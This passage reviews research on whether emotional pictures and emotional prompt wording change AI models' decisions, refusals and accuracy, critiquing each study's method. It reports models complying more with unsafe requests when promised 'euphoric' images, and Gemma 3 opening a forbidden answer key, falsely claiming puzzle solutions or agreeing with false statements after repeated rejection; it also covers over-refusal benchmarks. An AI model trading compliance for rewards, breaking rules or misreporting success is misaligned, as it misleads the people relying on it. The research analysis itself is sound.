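These six models date from 2024 or early 2025 and are now several generations old. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on current models. The closest study, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), tested the same version of LLaMA 3.2 together with Gemma 3 4B and the newer Qwen3-VL-4B.

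Shaw and colleagues took 30 photographs from a standard set that people had rated for valence: ten positive, ten neutral and ten negative. They left out people, animals and extreme scenes, so a typical negative picture showed rubbish and a typical neutral one showed a wall. Such pictures can't pass for a portrait of anyone in the story. After each picture the model chose between two actions in a short moral scenario. In 687 scenarios one action was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The average probability of choosing the right action was:

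| Model | No picture | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 96.1% |
| LLaMA 3.2 11B | 99.1% | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Compared with neutral pictures, negative ones lowered the probability of choosing the right action by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points across the three models. The odds of choosing the wrong action rose by a factor of roughly 1.6 to 2, similar to the figures for Qwen and Pixtral in the prisoner's dilemma. Positive pictures had almost the same results as neutral ones. This experiment is better evidence for carry-over than the prisoner's dilemma because it includes neutral pictures and removes the most obvious hint. However, it used only ten pictures per category, and the negative and neutral pictures, such as rubbish and a wall, differ in more than valence.

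LLaMA 3.2 had seemed immune to pictures of kind and aggressive people in a game, but in this experiment it was at least as sensitive as the other two models. Ong proposes studying what makes LLaMA resistant, but it may be resistant only in that game or only to that kind of picture.

In another 680 scenarios with no clearly right answer, the pictures shifted the models' choices by an average of 6.7 to 17.3 points. These larger figures ignore direction, so two opposite shifts of 10 points average to 10, not 0. They also compare each picture with no picture. They show that the choices were unstable, possibly because the pictures were a distraction, but they don't show that sad or unpleasant pictures push models in a particular direction. The paper's headline figure of 30% or more comes from experiments that used short emotional stories instead of pictures.

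A model's written reasoning sometimes shows why it took an irrelevant detail into account. When one of those stories described an untidy roommate, Qwen3-4B wrote that the user might be "in a bad mood" and reasoned about what such a person would be likely to do. It was using the story as a clue about the user's mood rather than taking on a mood itself. The absence of such remarks would prove little, because a picture may affect an answer without appearing in the explanation. In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models* (2025), models mentioned an irrelevant picture in only about a quarter of their reasoning traces.

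### Stressful scenes

A study with many more pictures seems at first to show a human-like effect of stress. In *Does the Emotional Understanding of LVLMs Vary Under High-Stress Environments*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) generated 540 images of people in 15 pairs of calm and stressful places, such as a peaceful mountain at sunrise and an erupting volcano. Each place appeared with 18 people of varying race, gender and age. Eight models received a picture and a conversation, then rated how strongly someone in the conversation would feel each of four emotions. Their scores depended on how close these ratings were to reference answers.

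Most of the models scored lower with the stressful places. Lee and colleagues relate this to findings that stress makes people worse at understanding others' emotions. One model, Qwen-VL-Chat, scored higher, which they attribute to its generally erratic answers.

However, the prompts told the models to answer as the person in the photograph, for instance with "Imagine you are the individual in this photo." Someone standing beside an erupting volcano might well judge a conversation differently. The reference answers appear to have been the same for both places, and if so, a model that played the person well would have scored lower. The models may therefore have scored lower because they followed the prompt, not because the pictures impaired them.

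The faces changed along with the surroundings, because Lee and colleagues asked the image generator for an expression that suited each setting. The stressful pictures therefore probably had more frightened faces, so even without the role-playing, the study could not have separated the effect of a stressful place from that of a frightened person. The study also measured accuracy at rating emotions, which is not direct evidence of what a model would agree to do.

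### When the picture shows the option

Pictures have much larger effects when they show the thing the model is choosing. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose between pairs of products, houses, hotels or job candidates from pictures alone. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all newer than those tested in the prisoner's dilemma. The researchers used an AI image editor to make some of the pictures more appealing without changing the underlying product, building or person. They showed each pair in both orders to rule out a preference for the first or second picture.

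A single round of editing raised the probability that a model would choose a picture by 20 to 40 percentage points. With the two better methods, repeated rounds of editing and feedback often added another 10 to 30 points. In the edited pictures, houses had twilight lighting and tidier surroundings, hotel rooms had plants and better furniture, and job candidates wore business clothes.

Some of these changes are good reasons to choose differently. Better furniture, for example, makes a hotel room better if the furniture really exists. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that presentation and substance are hard to separate and that some edits could rationally make an option more attractive. When they had a model even out the lighting, background and similar features of both pictures before the choice, the advantage of the edited pictures shrank but did not disappear.

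The researchers also tested 154 people, who chose the original pictures about 30% of the time and the once-edited versions 56% to 62% of the time. This gain of 26 to 32 points is well within the models' range. People and models responded to pictures to a similar degree here, but we don't need moods or priming to explain either response, because the picture was nearly all the information they had.

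News pictures are a less clear-cut case. Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, found that models were more willing to reshare news items that came with a picture, and called this a human-like bias. A photograph can be evidence that an event happened, so some increase in resharing might be reasonable for true stories. The increase is a fault when the story is false and the photograph doesn't support it.

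## Experiments that measured compliance and refusal

A model that defects in Ong's prisoner's dilemma or picks the hotel room with the better furniture has still done what the user asked. Fewer researchers have shown a model a picture and then counted how often it refused a request. Most of them used pictures that look dangerous or relate to the request, rather than pictures that are simply sad or cheerful. The main exception began as a study of what models seem to like and dislike.

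### Pictures that please or upset a model

For the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), researchers at the nonprofit gave 56 models pairs of experiences, such as two conversations or two pictures, and asked which one had made the model "more happy / less sad". From the answers they calculated a score for each experience. They assumed that the value a model puts on an experience varies around a mean μ with a standard deviation σ. On that assumption, the probability that a model prefers A to B is

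P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ turns a position on the bell curve into a probability. If A has a mean of 1, B has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose A about 76% of the time.

The researchers also asked models to rate their happiness from 1 to 7 after an experience. According to Williams, these ratings had an average correlation of 0.47 with the scores across 42 models, and the two measures matched more closely in more capable models.

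Models learn to refuse some of the lowest-scoring requests. In the Center for AI Safety's list of common interactions, writing good news scores 1.09, a user in crisis scores −1.34, and an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules scores −1.63. Low scores may therefore partly reflect refusal training, which makes it harder to treat them as an independent cause of refusal.

The researchers computed euphoric images to score as high as possible with one particular model, and dysphoric images to score as low as possible. People see only coloured static in both. The models describe the euphoric images as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman with a laughing baby, and the dysphoric ones as distorted faces, blood and crawling ants.

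*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an online guide to the research, gives most of the figures. In one ranking, euphoric images placed above at least 97% of 644 written descriptions, including "cancer is cured", and dysphoric images placed below 99% of them, including one of an asteroid destroying the Earth. With a euphoric image, the models' average self-reported happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and their replies became more cheerful. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed, so the images had not simply confused them.

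Dysphoric images had the opposite effect on what models wrote. *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks* (Gioino, 2026) reports that one model described the future in one word, "grim", and that a request for a haiku produced lines about chaos and rebellion. Gloomy text is a likely continuation of gloomy input, such as static that a model interprets as a bleeding face, so these replies don't necessarily reflect a mood.

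The researchers also tested whether models would seek out the euphoric images. A model had four options that looked alike, each leading to a different kind of picture: euphoric images, pleasant natural pictures, unpleasant natural pictures or dysphoric images. It had to try each option once before choosing freely. Over 100 rounds, the euphoric option made up 82% of the choices by Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, 78% of those by Qwen3-VL-32B and 61% of those by Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, whereas choosing at random would give 25%. The models had ranked the euphoric images highest and learned from experience which option led to them. These choices are better evidence of a stable preference than ratings are, but they were about the images themselves, so they don't show that seeing an image changes an unrelated decision.

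A euphoric image computed for one model has little or no effect on another. By contrast, nearly any recent model should rate an ordinary photograph of a crying child as unpleasant, because in Nowicki and colleagues' tests, several companies' models rated the pleasantness of photographs much as people do. If euphoric images worked through that shared understanding of emotion, they should work on other models too, so they probably exploit quirks of the model they were made for.

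### Compliance for a reward

In the compliance test, the researchers sent models unsafe requests while offering a euphoric image as a reward, threatening them with a dysphoric one, or using neutral images for comparison. The models complied most often in the euphoric condition and least often in the dysphoric one, according to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments*. The differences were usually no more than 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. Gioino gives no figures but also writes that models that had seen euphoric images were more willing to do things they would normally refuse if someone promised them more of these images.

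The promise of another euphoric image makes this a test of incentives. If the model complies to get that image, its compliance doesn't show that seeing the first one made it more compliant. To test exposure alone, the researchers would have had to show the images without offering or threatening anything.

Another of their results comes closer to that. They gave models a tool for ending a conversation, and models used it more in conversations they scored as very negative. Gioino reports that a euphoric image made a model less likely to use the tool, apparently without the model being promised anything. Staying in a conversation is a weak form of cooperation, though, because a model can stay and still refuse every request.

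The size of the compliance effect is hard to judge without the starting rates. A rise from 2% to 7% has an odds ratio of about 3.7, while a rise from 50% to 55% has an odds ratio of about 1.2, the same as the generous estimate for incidental emotional pictures in people. Models refuse most plainly unsafe requests, so the starting rates may well have been low, and a rise of a few points would then be a considerable change in the odds. The researchers suggest that the effect was limited because safety training still takes priority over preferences in current models.

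In one of the models, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the euphoric images scored higher than the best natural picture. If promising a euphoric image usually adds less than 5 points, promising a photograph of a puppy would presumably add even less. But a photograph could also affect compliance in ways unrelated to its value as a reward, for example by making a request look more sinister. The experiment doesn't show how large those effects could be.

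A person looking at the same images would see static, so there is no human result to compare with the models' behaviour. The models' choices could come from preferences alone, without any state that resembles feeling good or bad, an objection Williams makes to this line of research in general.

### Alarming pictures and harmless requests

Research on over-refusal has used recognisable pictures. An early benchmark, *MOSSBench* (2024), has 300 harmless requests, each with a picture that might make a model refuse. The requests fall into three groups: exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation. A toy gun would be an example of exaggerated risk, because it looks more dangerous than it is.

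*MOSSBench* also divides a model's response into perceiving the picture, working out the user's intent and judging whether an answer is safe, which helps separate different reasons for the same refusal. A model might mistake the toy for a real gun, recognise the toy but infer that the user may be planning a robbery, or interpret both the picture and the request correctly and still refuse. The first two are factual errors, so carry-over resembling priming is a plausible explanation mainly for the third.

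In *DUAL-Bench*, a larger benchmark, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) gave 18 models the same request with every image: "Describe the image." Each image showed a written instruction, either a harmful one or a harmless version with the dangerous parts replaced. They consider the ideal answer to the harmful version to be a "safe completion", which describes the picture and warns about the text without repeating its details. The table shows six of the models.

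| Model | Refusals, harmless text | Refusals, harmful text | Safe completions, harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Changing the picture raised GPT-4.1's refusals by 70 points, even though the three-word request stayed the same. No experiment with an emotional picture has produced a similar effect. But the request was about the picture, and the change altered the meaning of the text in it, so the model was responding to relevant information.

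In the refusal column, the human answers used as a standard count as 100% refusals and 100% safe completions, which suggests that the scoring treats a good safe completion as a kind of refusal. If so, nearly all of GPT-5 Nano's "refusals" were the answers that Ren and colleagues wanted, while almost none of GPT-4.1's were. GPT-5 Nano's higher refusal rate makes it look more overcautious than GPT-5, but it did better by the benchmark's own standard.

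Li and colleagues come closer to a test of incidental pictures, because they also paired harmful pictures with unrelated, harmless questions from a general collection. They used either an ordinary picture of something harmful or a picture of harmful text. Refusals of the harmless questions rose in all ten models, though by very different amounts:

| Model | No picture | Harmful scene | Harmful text as a picture |
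|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 6.1% | 41.6% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 24.8% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.8% | 17.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% | 17.5% | 10.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 3.0% | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.9% | 3.5% | 11.7% |

In eight of the ten models, harmful text had a larger effect than a harmful scene. Li and colleagues think this is because models learned most of their refusal behaviour from text, and reading the words in a picture activates it. If they are right, whether a picture causes a refusal depends less on how upsetting it is than on how easily the model can turn it into words it associates with refusing. A photograph of a crying child might then have little effect, because models don't learn to associate "a child is crying" with refusing.

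The main results only compare refusal rates on the harmless questions with and without a harmful picture. Adding any picture, even a blank one, can raise or lower a model's refusal rate, so the increases may not all come from the harmful content. Some models may also have treated the question as being about the picture. For example, a model could easily connect a photograph of a weapon with an unrelated question about storage.

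Li and colleagues tested that connection directly with another request, which told the model that the picture showed an activity and asked for the steps to perform it. When the scene was harmful, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking to 93.4% in Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3.5-9B refused only 17.5% of the time when the request didn't concern the harmful scene, so it was apparently responding mostly to the request and only partly to the unpleasantness of the picture.

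### Refusing to answer about a clear picture

The instructions that accompany a picture can change refusals as much as the picture does. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) asked three models everyday questions about photographs, using 2,000 questions from each of three collections. They asked each question twice with the same picture, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible.

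With ordinary instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.6 answered essentially every question. With the cautious instructions, Qwen3-VL-8B abstained on 28% to 56% of questions, depending on the collection, and LLaVA-1.6 on 3% to 13%. Phi-3-Vision abstained on 4% to 7% with ordinary instructions and 36% to 44% with cautious ones. The published table labels these figures as percentages (0.32, 0.28 and so on), but they must be proportions, because 0.32% of 2,000 questions would be 6.4 abstentions.

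Gupta and Chakraborty argue that the models could still see the answer when they abstained. They compared the model's score for the first token of its reply, known as a logit, with the score for the same token after they had corrupted the picture:

visual influence = logit with the clear picture − logit with the corrupted picture

The difference remained when models abstained, so the picture was still influencing them. Gupta and Chakraborty then found a direction in the models' internal activity that separated abstentions from answers. When they suppressed this direction, the models answered again, with the same picture and no retraining.

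These tests show that the cautious instructions affected the models' decision to answer, but they don't quite show that the models could have answered correctly. The first token of an abstention is usually something like "Not" or "Sorry". If a clear picture affects the score for "Sorry", the model may be using the picture to decide that it isn't sure. The study also counts a question as answerable if the model gave any answer under ordinary instructions, even a wrong one. So some of the abstentions may have been sensible, particularly for questions about objects that are hard to make out.

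A model should decline to answer a question when the picture doesn't provide enough evidence. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) uses such questions, including ones with false premises and vague descriptions, to compare an instruction to refuse when evidence is lacking with a general instruction to refuse whatever should not be answered. Each instruction is placed either before or after the question. The distinction also matters for emotional pictures, because a simple count of refusals includes both "I can't tell from this photograph" and "I won't help with that." If a sad picture increased the first kind of refusal, that would not mean the model had become stricter about harm.

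Cautious instructions could make a test of emotional pictures more sensitive, just as borderline requests do, because when a model abstains about a third of the time, that rate can rise or fall.

### When the picture should change the answer

A model is sometimes wrong to ignore the picture. MSSBench, a 2024 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, tests whether models use a picture to judge whether it is safe to help. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes it as 1,820 pairs of pictures and requests, half of them safe and half unsafe. Some involve a chatbot and others an assistant that acts in a physical setting, such as a household robot. The score is the share of cases in which the model's decision matches human annotators' judgment.

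A model that always helps or always refuses would score 50% on such a benchmark. To score higher, it has to respond differently to safe and unsafe pictures, so a change in compliance between them is the intended result.

A high score still wouldn't prove that the model had understood the danger, because dangerous scenes also tend to look alarming. Suppose that 80% of the unsafe pictures and 20% of the safe ones are alarming. A model that understood only whether a picture looked alarming, and refused whenever it did, would get 80% right. Testing whether the model understands the danger requires varying the danger and the mood of the picture separately. For example, a user might send one of these pictures and ask, "How do I light this?"

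| | Lighting it is safe | Lighting it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Calm picture | A candle on a dinner table | A charcoal barbecue in a tidy living room |
| Alarming picture | A candle in a blood-spattered Halloween skull | A gas heater in a room full of wreckage and leaking fuel |

A model that responds to the danger would help light both candles but warn against lighting the heater or the barbecue, because the barbecue could fill the room with carbon monoxide. A model that responds to the picture's mood would refuse to help with the candle with the skull and explain how to light the barbecue. Benchmarks such as MOSSBench cover cases that look alarming but are safe, and MSSBench includes both safe and unsafe cases. But neither keeps the danger the same while changing only how upsetting the picture is, so their results can't show how much emotion contributes.

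This also limits what one can conclude from a model's mistakes. If a model refuses to help with the skull, it may have reacted to the blood, or it may have misread the picture as showing someone hurt. In the second case, the refusal would be reasonable given the misreading.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

No published study appears to have varied only the emotional tone of a picture unrelated to a request and measured whether a model complied. Such a study would need pictures that differ in how sad or cheerful they are but give the model no information about the request, no reward and no sign of danger.

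Zhang and colleagues' study of blank images has most of the other elements needed to test this, but it has no ratings of the emotion in its everyday photographs. One condition used a single photograph, and another used a set of twenty.

In most settings, the single photograph changed refusals about as much as the blank image did, so its content evidently made little difference. This is some reason to expect any emotional effect to be small, since it would have to come from the content. But the evidence is weak because everyday photographs are unlikely to include anything as upsetting as a crying child.

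In a few models, refusal rates varied considerably with the choice of photograph. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct refused 26.5% of the harmless requests with the single photograph but only 15.4% with the set of twenty. For harmful requests, the figures were 81.5% and 69.2%. If the single photograph had been sad and the twenty neutral, a researcher could have reported that sadness raised refusals by 11 or 12 percentage points. The cause of these differences is unknown. Each of the twenty photographs accompanied a different twentieth of the requests, about 66 harmless ones, so the effect of a picture is hard to separate from the effect of the requests paired with it.

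It is also unclear from existing results how a sad picture would affect compliance. Li and colleagues' harmful scenes made models refuse more, and so did the threat of dysphoric images. This may not be true of all unpleasant content, because the scenes contained signs of harm and the threat gave the model a reason to refuse. A sad picture with neither might have no effect, or it might make the model more helpful.

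Much of the material for a first test already exists. Researchers could pair Shaw and colleagues' rated photographs with the public collection of requests that Zhang and colleagues used, though the picture of a crying child would have to come from another set.

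## Emotional wording in prompts and how its effects held up

Researchers have studied emotional text for longer than emotional pictures, and have already retested it on newer models. Most of this work measures how accurately a model answers, not whether it complies, but it is still a useful guide to how claims about emotion and AI models hold up under further testing.

### EmotionPrompt

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues added one of 11 sentences to the end of ordinary prompts, a method they called EmotionPrompt. One sentence was "This is very important to my career." Others were encouraging, such as "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence." They tested six models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, on 24 fairly simple tasks and 21 harder ones, and reported relative improvements of 8% on the simple tasks and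 115% on the harder ones.

Both figures come from the best-performing sentence rather than a typical one. The table shows the average scores with the benchmarks' own prompts. Scores on the simple tasks are percentages, while on the harder tasks 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert level.

| Tasks | Original prompt | Average over the 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
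| Simple, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| Harder, no worked examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

Li and colleagues picked the best sentence after seeing the scores, which would make it look effective even if none of the sentences worked. If 11 sentences had no effect and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would beat the average by about 1.6 points.

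The 115% seems to be the average of two gains. The best sentence raised the score on the harder tasks by 17% with the benchmark's own prompts and by 213% with prompts written by a computer program, but the second gain was only from 2.39 to 7.47.

The effect also depended on the model. On the simple tasks without examples, the emotional sentences, on average, helped three models and hurt the other three. The score of GPT-4, the strongest of the six, fell from 80.75% to 78.96%.

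Emotion may not have caused the gains that did occur. One of the 11 sentences is only a request for a confidence score. The most effective addition on the harder tasks combines a mention of the user's career with requests for a confidence score and an explanation, and those requests could help without any emotion.

One of the team's tests comes closer to measuring compliance, because it recorded how often an answer provided any information. With the added sentences, ChatGPT's share of informative answers rose from 53% to 68% on average, while the share for Vicuna, an open model, fell from 32% to 5%. The request for a confidence score had the largest effect on ChatGPT, raising its share to 94%. The unemotional instruction "Let's think step by step" reduced Vicuna's share to zero.

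### The follow-up with pictures

The same team soon extended the method to pictures unrelated to the tasks. In *The Good, The Bad, and Why* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), they reported that pictures of things people want, such as money, improved models' scores by about 15%. Pictures expressing strong emotions cut scores by 53% on simple tasks and 38% on harder ones.

The researchers used an image generator to make five pictures for each of six emotions. For comparison they used the prompt without a picture, or with a small black picture if the model required one. The scores on the harder tasks were:

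| Picture | LLaVA-13b | BLIP2 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or small black picture | 20.92 | 13.93 | 14.31 |
| Happiness | 10.49 | 8.39 | 3.95 |
| Surprise | 9.73 | 3.51 | 2.45 |
| Disgust | 8.87 | 6.29 | 5.65 |
| Sadness | 9.43 | 7.41 | 0.93 |
| Anger | 10.02 | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| Fear | 12.02 | 6.05 | 2.62 |

Happy pictures cut the scores by 40% to 72%, so unpleasantness cannot be the main cause. This fits Li and colleagues' theory that any strong arousal uses up attention. But when they ranked seven of their emotional sentences by arousal, they found no clear relation to performance. They had no ordinary unemotional pictures for comparison, so distraction alone could explain the drop.

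On the simple tasks, each model's published score is the same for all six emotions: 0.48 for LLaVA, 0.08 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for CogVLM. Either the choice of emotion made no difference or the table contains a mistake.

GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted pictures, could always write a number in words (such as "twenty-six" for 26) without a picture, but succeeded only 5% of the time with an emotional one. Adding a sentence about a distressing event raised its success rate to between 29% and 47%, depending on the sentence. If emotion had caused the failures, more negative emotion should have made them more frequent. It is more likely that the picture distracted the model from the task and the extra text partly corrected this, though the published scores can't confirm it.

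### Retests on newer models

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short emotional sentence before questions from six benchmarks, covering subjects from arithmetic to medicine. The sentences expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise. One sad sentence was "I feel like crying over this mess." In most cases the models' accuracy hardly changed.

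They published full figures for a set of school mathematics problems, which they also tried paraphrasing. The table averages the results for the six emotions.

| Model | Original question | Emotional sentence added | Question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 93.7% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.0% | 94.9% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.9% | 93.9% | 90.5% |

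Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, while the largest average change from the emotional sentences was 1 point. Some of the paraphrases may have accidentally changed the problem, so this doesn't prove that models are that sensitive to harmless rewording. But it shows that researchers who rewrite a whole prompt to make it emotional could easily mistake the effect of the rewriting for an effect of emotion.

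Stronger emotional wording made little difference to accuracy on medical questions. Zhao and colleagues compared "I am sad" with "I am very sad" and "I am extremely sad", and did the same for the other emotions. Accuracy stayed close to its normal level throughout. Sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o.

The effects of the emotional sentences varied most on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context interacts with reasoning about people's intentions and beliefs. Borderline requests also require a model to judge intentions, so emotion might affect responses to them more than it affects arithmetic.

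Zhao and colleagues then trained a small program to pick the most suitable emotion for each question. This worked better than using one emotion throughout, and they conclude that the variation between questions is not just noise. They may be right, but they did not train a similar program to choose among six unemotional sentences, so the program's advantage could come from differences in wording that have nothing to do with emotion.

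These results count against the general idea that emotional wording reliably changes how well models perform. They are not a direct replication of EmotionPrompt, because a user who says they are sad is not offering encouragement or mentioning their career.

### Small averages and large swings

A prompt's wording can have an average effect near zero and still cause large changes on individual questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave two OpenAI models 198 difficult science questions. They asked each question 100 times starting with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times starting with "I order you to answer the following question."

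The researchers counted how many questions GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each got right every time, at least 90% of the time, and more than half the time. Only one of these six comparisons showed a significant difference. When the prompt said "please", the share of questions that GPT-4o mini got right more than half the time was about 6 percentage points higher.

Yet on one question, GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the two wordings, and on another it differed by 63 points in the opposite direction. Meincke and colleagues picked the largest differences from 198 questions without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even so, with 100 answers per wording, chance would rarely produce a gap much larger than 20 points. The wording mattered for those questions, but there is no sign that politeness was the reason, since it seemed to help as often as it hurt.

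A tester who tried only one of those questions could have reported a huge effect of politeness or of rudeness. The same could happen to someone who tests a single borderline request with two photographs.

*Mind Your Tone* (2025) did find an average effect of tone, with models doing better on multiple-choice questions when the prompts were rude. The researchers interpret this as sensitivity to superficial cues and do not recommend being rude. Encouragement, politeness and rudeness have each produced better results in some test, as one would expect if wording matters in ways that are hard to predict from its emotional tone.

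### Can a model be made anxious?

Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, gave 12 models a psychiatric questionnaire with 21 statements, such as "I feel agonized over my problems". Each statement had four possible answers, from "almost never" to "almost always". Six models gave reasonably consistent answers when the researchers rephrased the statements and changed the order of the options, and the rest of the study used only those six.

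The researchers then put a text of about 100 words before each statement, describing either something that would make the model anxious or a neutral fact. All six models had higher anxiety scores after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones, so the texts changed how the models described themselves. But a model may answer "often" to a question about worry because the conversation already describes being worried, so the score need not measure a state that would affect anything else.

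To see whether a later decision changed, the researchers used questions designed to reveal social bias. In one, a grandfather and grandson try to book a cab with an app, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, and naming either person counts as biased.

Compared with no text, the anxious texts multiplied the odds of a biased answer by about 1.9 and the neutral texts by about 2.0. The two effects were statistically indistinguishable. These estimates allow for differences in anxiety scores, which had a small additional effect, with the odds rising by about 8% for each extra unit on the anxiety scale.

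Coda-Forno and colleagues emphasise that additional effect, which is the only part of the result that supports a specific role for anxiety. The effect did not appear in GPT-4 or Claude-1. Both gave far fewer biased answers than the other models, and the researchers suspect that the test questions were in their training data, which OpenAI has confirmed for GPT-4. The missing effect in these two models is therefore weak evidence against the anxiety explanation, and the large effect of neutral text is stronger evidence against it.

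That large effect is relevant to compliance because saying there isn't enough information is a way of declining to answer. An irrelevant paragraph made models decline less often whether or not its wording was anxious, much as a blank white picture can change how often a model refuses.

### Demanding an answer that isn't there

Pressure is another kind of emotional wording, and researchers have tested it together with pictures. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Tone Matters*, generated 600 images in which the detail requested was missing or unreadable, such as a blurred name on a badge. The only honest response was to say so. They put five increasingly forceful prompts to three open vision-language models:

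1. "Is the name clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No."
2. "Please attempt to transcribe the name printed on the badge."
3. An instruction to transcribe the name accurately.
4. A statement that the model is required to transcribe it.
5. An order to provide the name immediately "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

Invented answers became much more common between the first and second prompts, but then became less common at the third prompt in Qwen3-VL-8B, the fourth in Qwen2-VL-7B and the fifth in MiniCPM-V 2.6. Hong and colleagues suggest that forceful language can trigger a model's safety training and lead it to refuse.

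The jump after the first prompt is weak evidence about the effect of pressure, because the task changed from answering yes or no to writing out a name. The word "attempt" in the second prompt also encourages guessing. In the published examples, the fifth prompt for clocks asks for "the name on the clock" instead of the time. Because each level had only one wording, any of these details could have raised or lowered the rate of invented answers.

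According to the paper's introduction, stronger demands consistently reduced invented answers, but according to its conclusion, they generally increased them. Neither summary describes all three models well. The safest interpretation is that more pressure does not reliably produce more compliance, and that the level at which the trend reverses depends on the model.

One reply from the fifth level also shows why the kind of refusal a study counts matters. The model refused to give the name on a badge because doing so might "compromise privacy". It was right to refuse, but it did not recognise that the name was unreadable.

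### A history of rejection

The strongest recent evidence that emotional context changes a model's behaviour comes from conversations in which the user keeps rejecting its work. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues studied such conversations with Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026). They define "functional welfare" as behaviour that resembles that of a being doing well or badly, and that varies with how well the model represents itself as doing at its goals. The term does not imply that the model feels anything.

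In one test, the user rejected the model's answers to ordinary requests four times. A second AI model rated the frustration in the first model's reply at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in similar conversations without rejection. The rating dropped to almost zero once the user asked a neutral question, although the first model's own reports of negative feeling stayed higher.

A second experiment used 72 new scenarios to test whether rejection also affected what the model did. After up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, the model had a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, it could claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, open an answer key it had been told not to read, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% after seven rejections, an odds ratio of about 1.9.

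Almost all of the increase came from reading the answer key, which became 38 percentage points more common. Before opening it, the model wrote that it had "exhausted all logical approaches", which is as much a practical reason as an emotional one. A model can infer from seven rejections, but not from seven neutral replies, that its method isn't working. The rejections were therefore relevant to the decision, in the sense used for pictures, so their effect is not clear evidence of carry-over.

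Jhaveri and colleagues found mixed evidence of a more general state. Readings of frustration and desperation in the model's internal activity predicted misbehaviour even after the researchers allowed for the number of rejections. But rejection did not make the model worse at a different task, correcting errors in arithmetic. Steering the model towards desperation lowered misbehaviour by 4.0 points, about as much as steering it in a random direction (4.2 points). The researchers point out that they steered only weakly, so this is not strong evidence that desperation plays no part.

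Another test used conversations with a distressed user and no rejection, which is the closest of the tests to a photograph of a crying child. The model's replies scored only 0.58 out of 10 for frustration, but its internal reading for desperation rose more than in any of the tests with rejection. This would make sense if the model was representing the user's desperation and not its own. The published behaviour results cover rejection only, so they don't show whether a distressed user would make the model more likely to break a rule.

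### Which findings lasted, and what to expect from pictures

No particular emotion has yet been shown to have the same effect across different models, wordings and tasks. In part of the original study, encouragement had no general benefit for GPT-4. Anxiety had an extra effect in four of six models, and the effect of rejection has been shown in one model, mostly for one kind of rule-breaking.

Adding almost anything to a prompt can change a model's answers, and this finding has held up much better than those about emotional wording. Neutral paragraphs, happy pictures and blank images have all changed answers, in different models and on different tasks. The direction of the change varies between models, so a result from one model is a poor guide to how another will respond.

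The two EmotionPrompt studies and the anxiety study had plenty of answers, but they mostly lacked an unemotional sentence or picture to compare with the emotional one. Collecting more answers would not have fixed that. This problem differs from the one that undermined much of the priming research in people, where samples were often too small.

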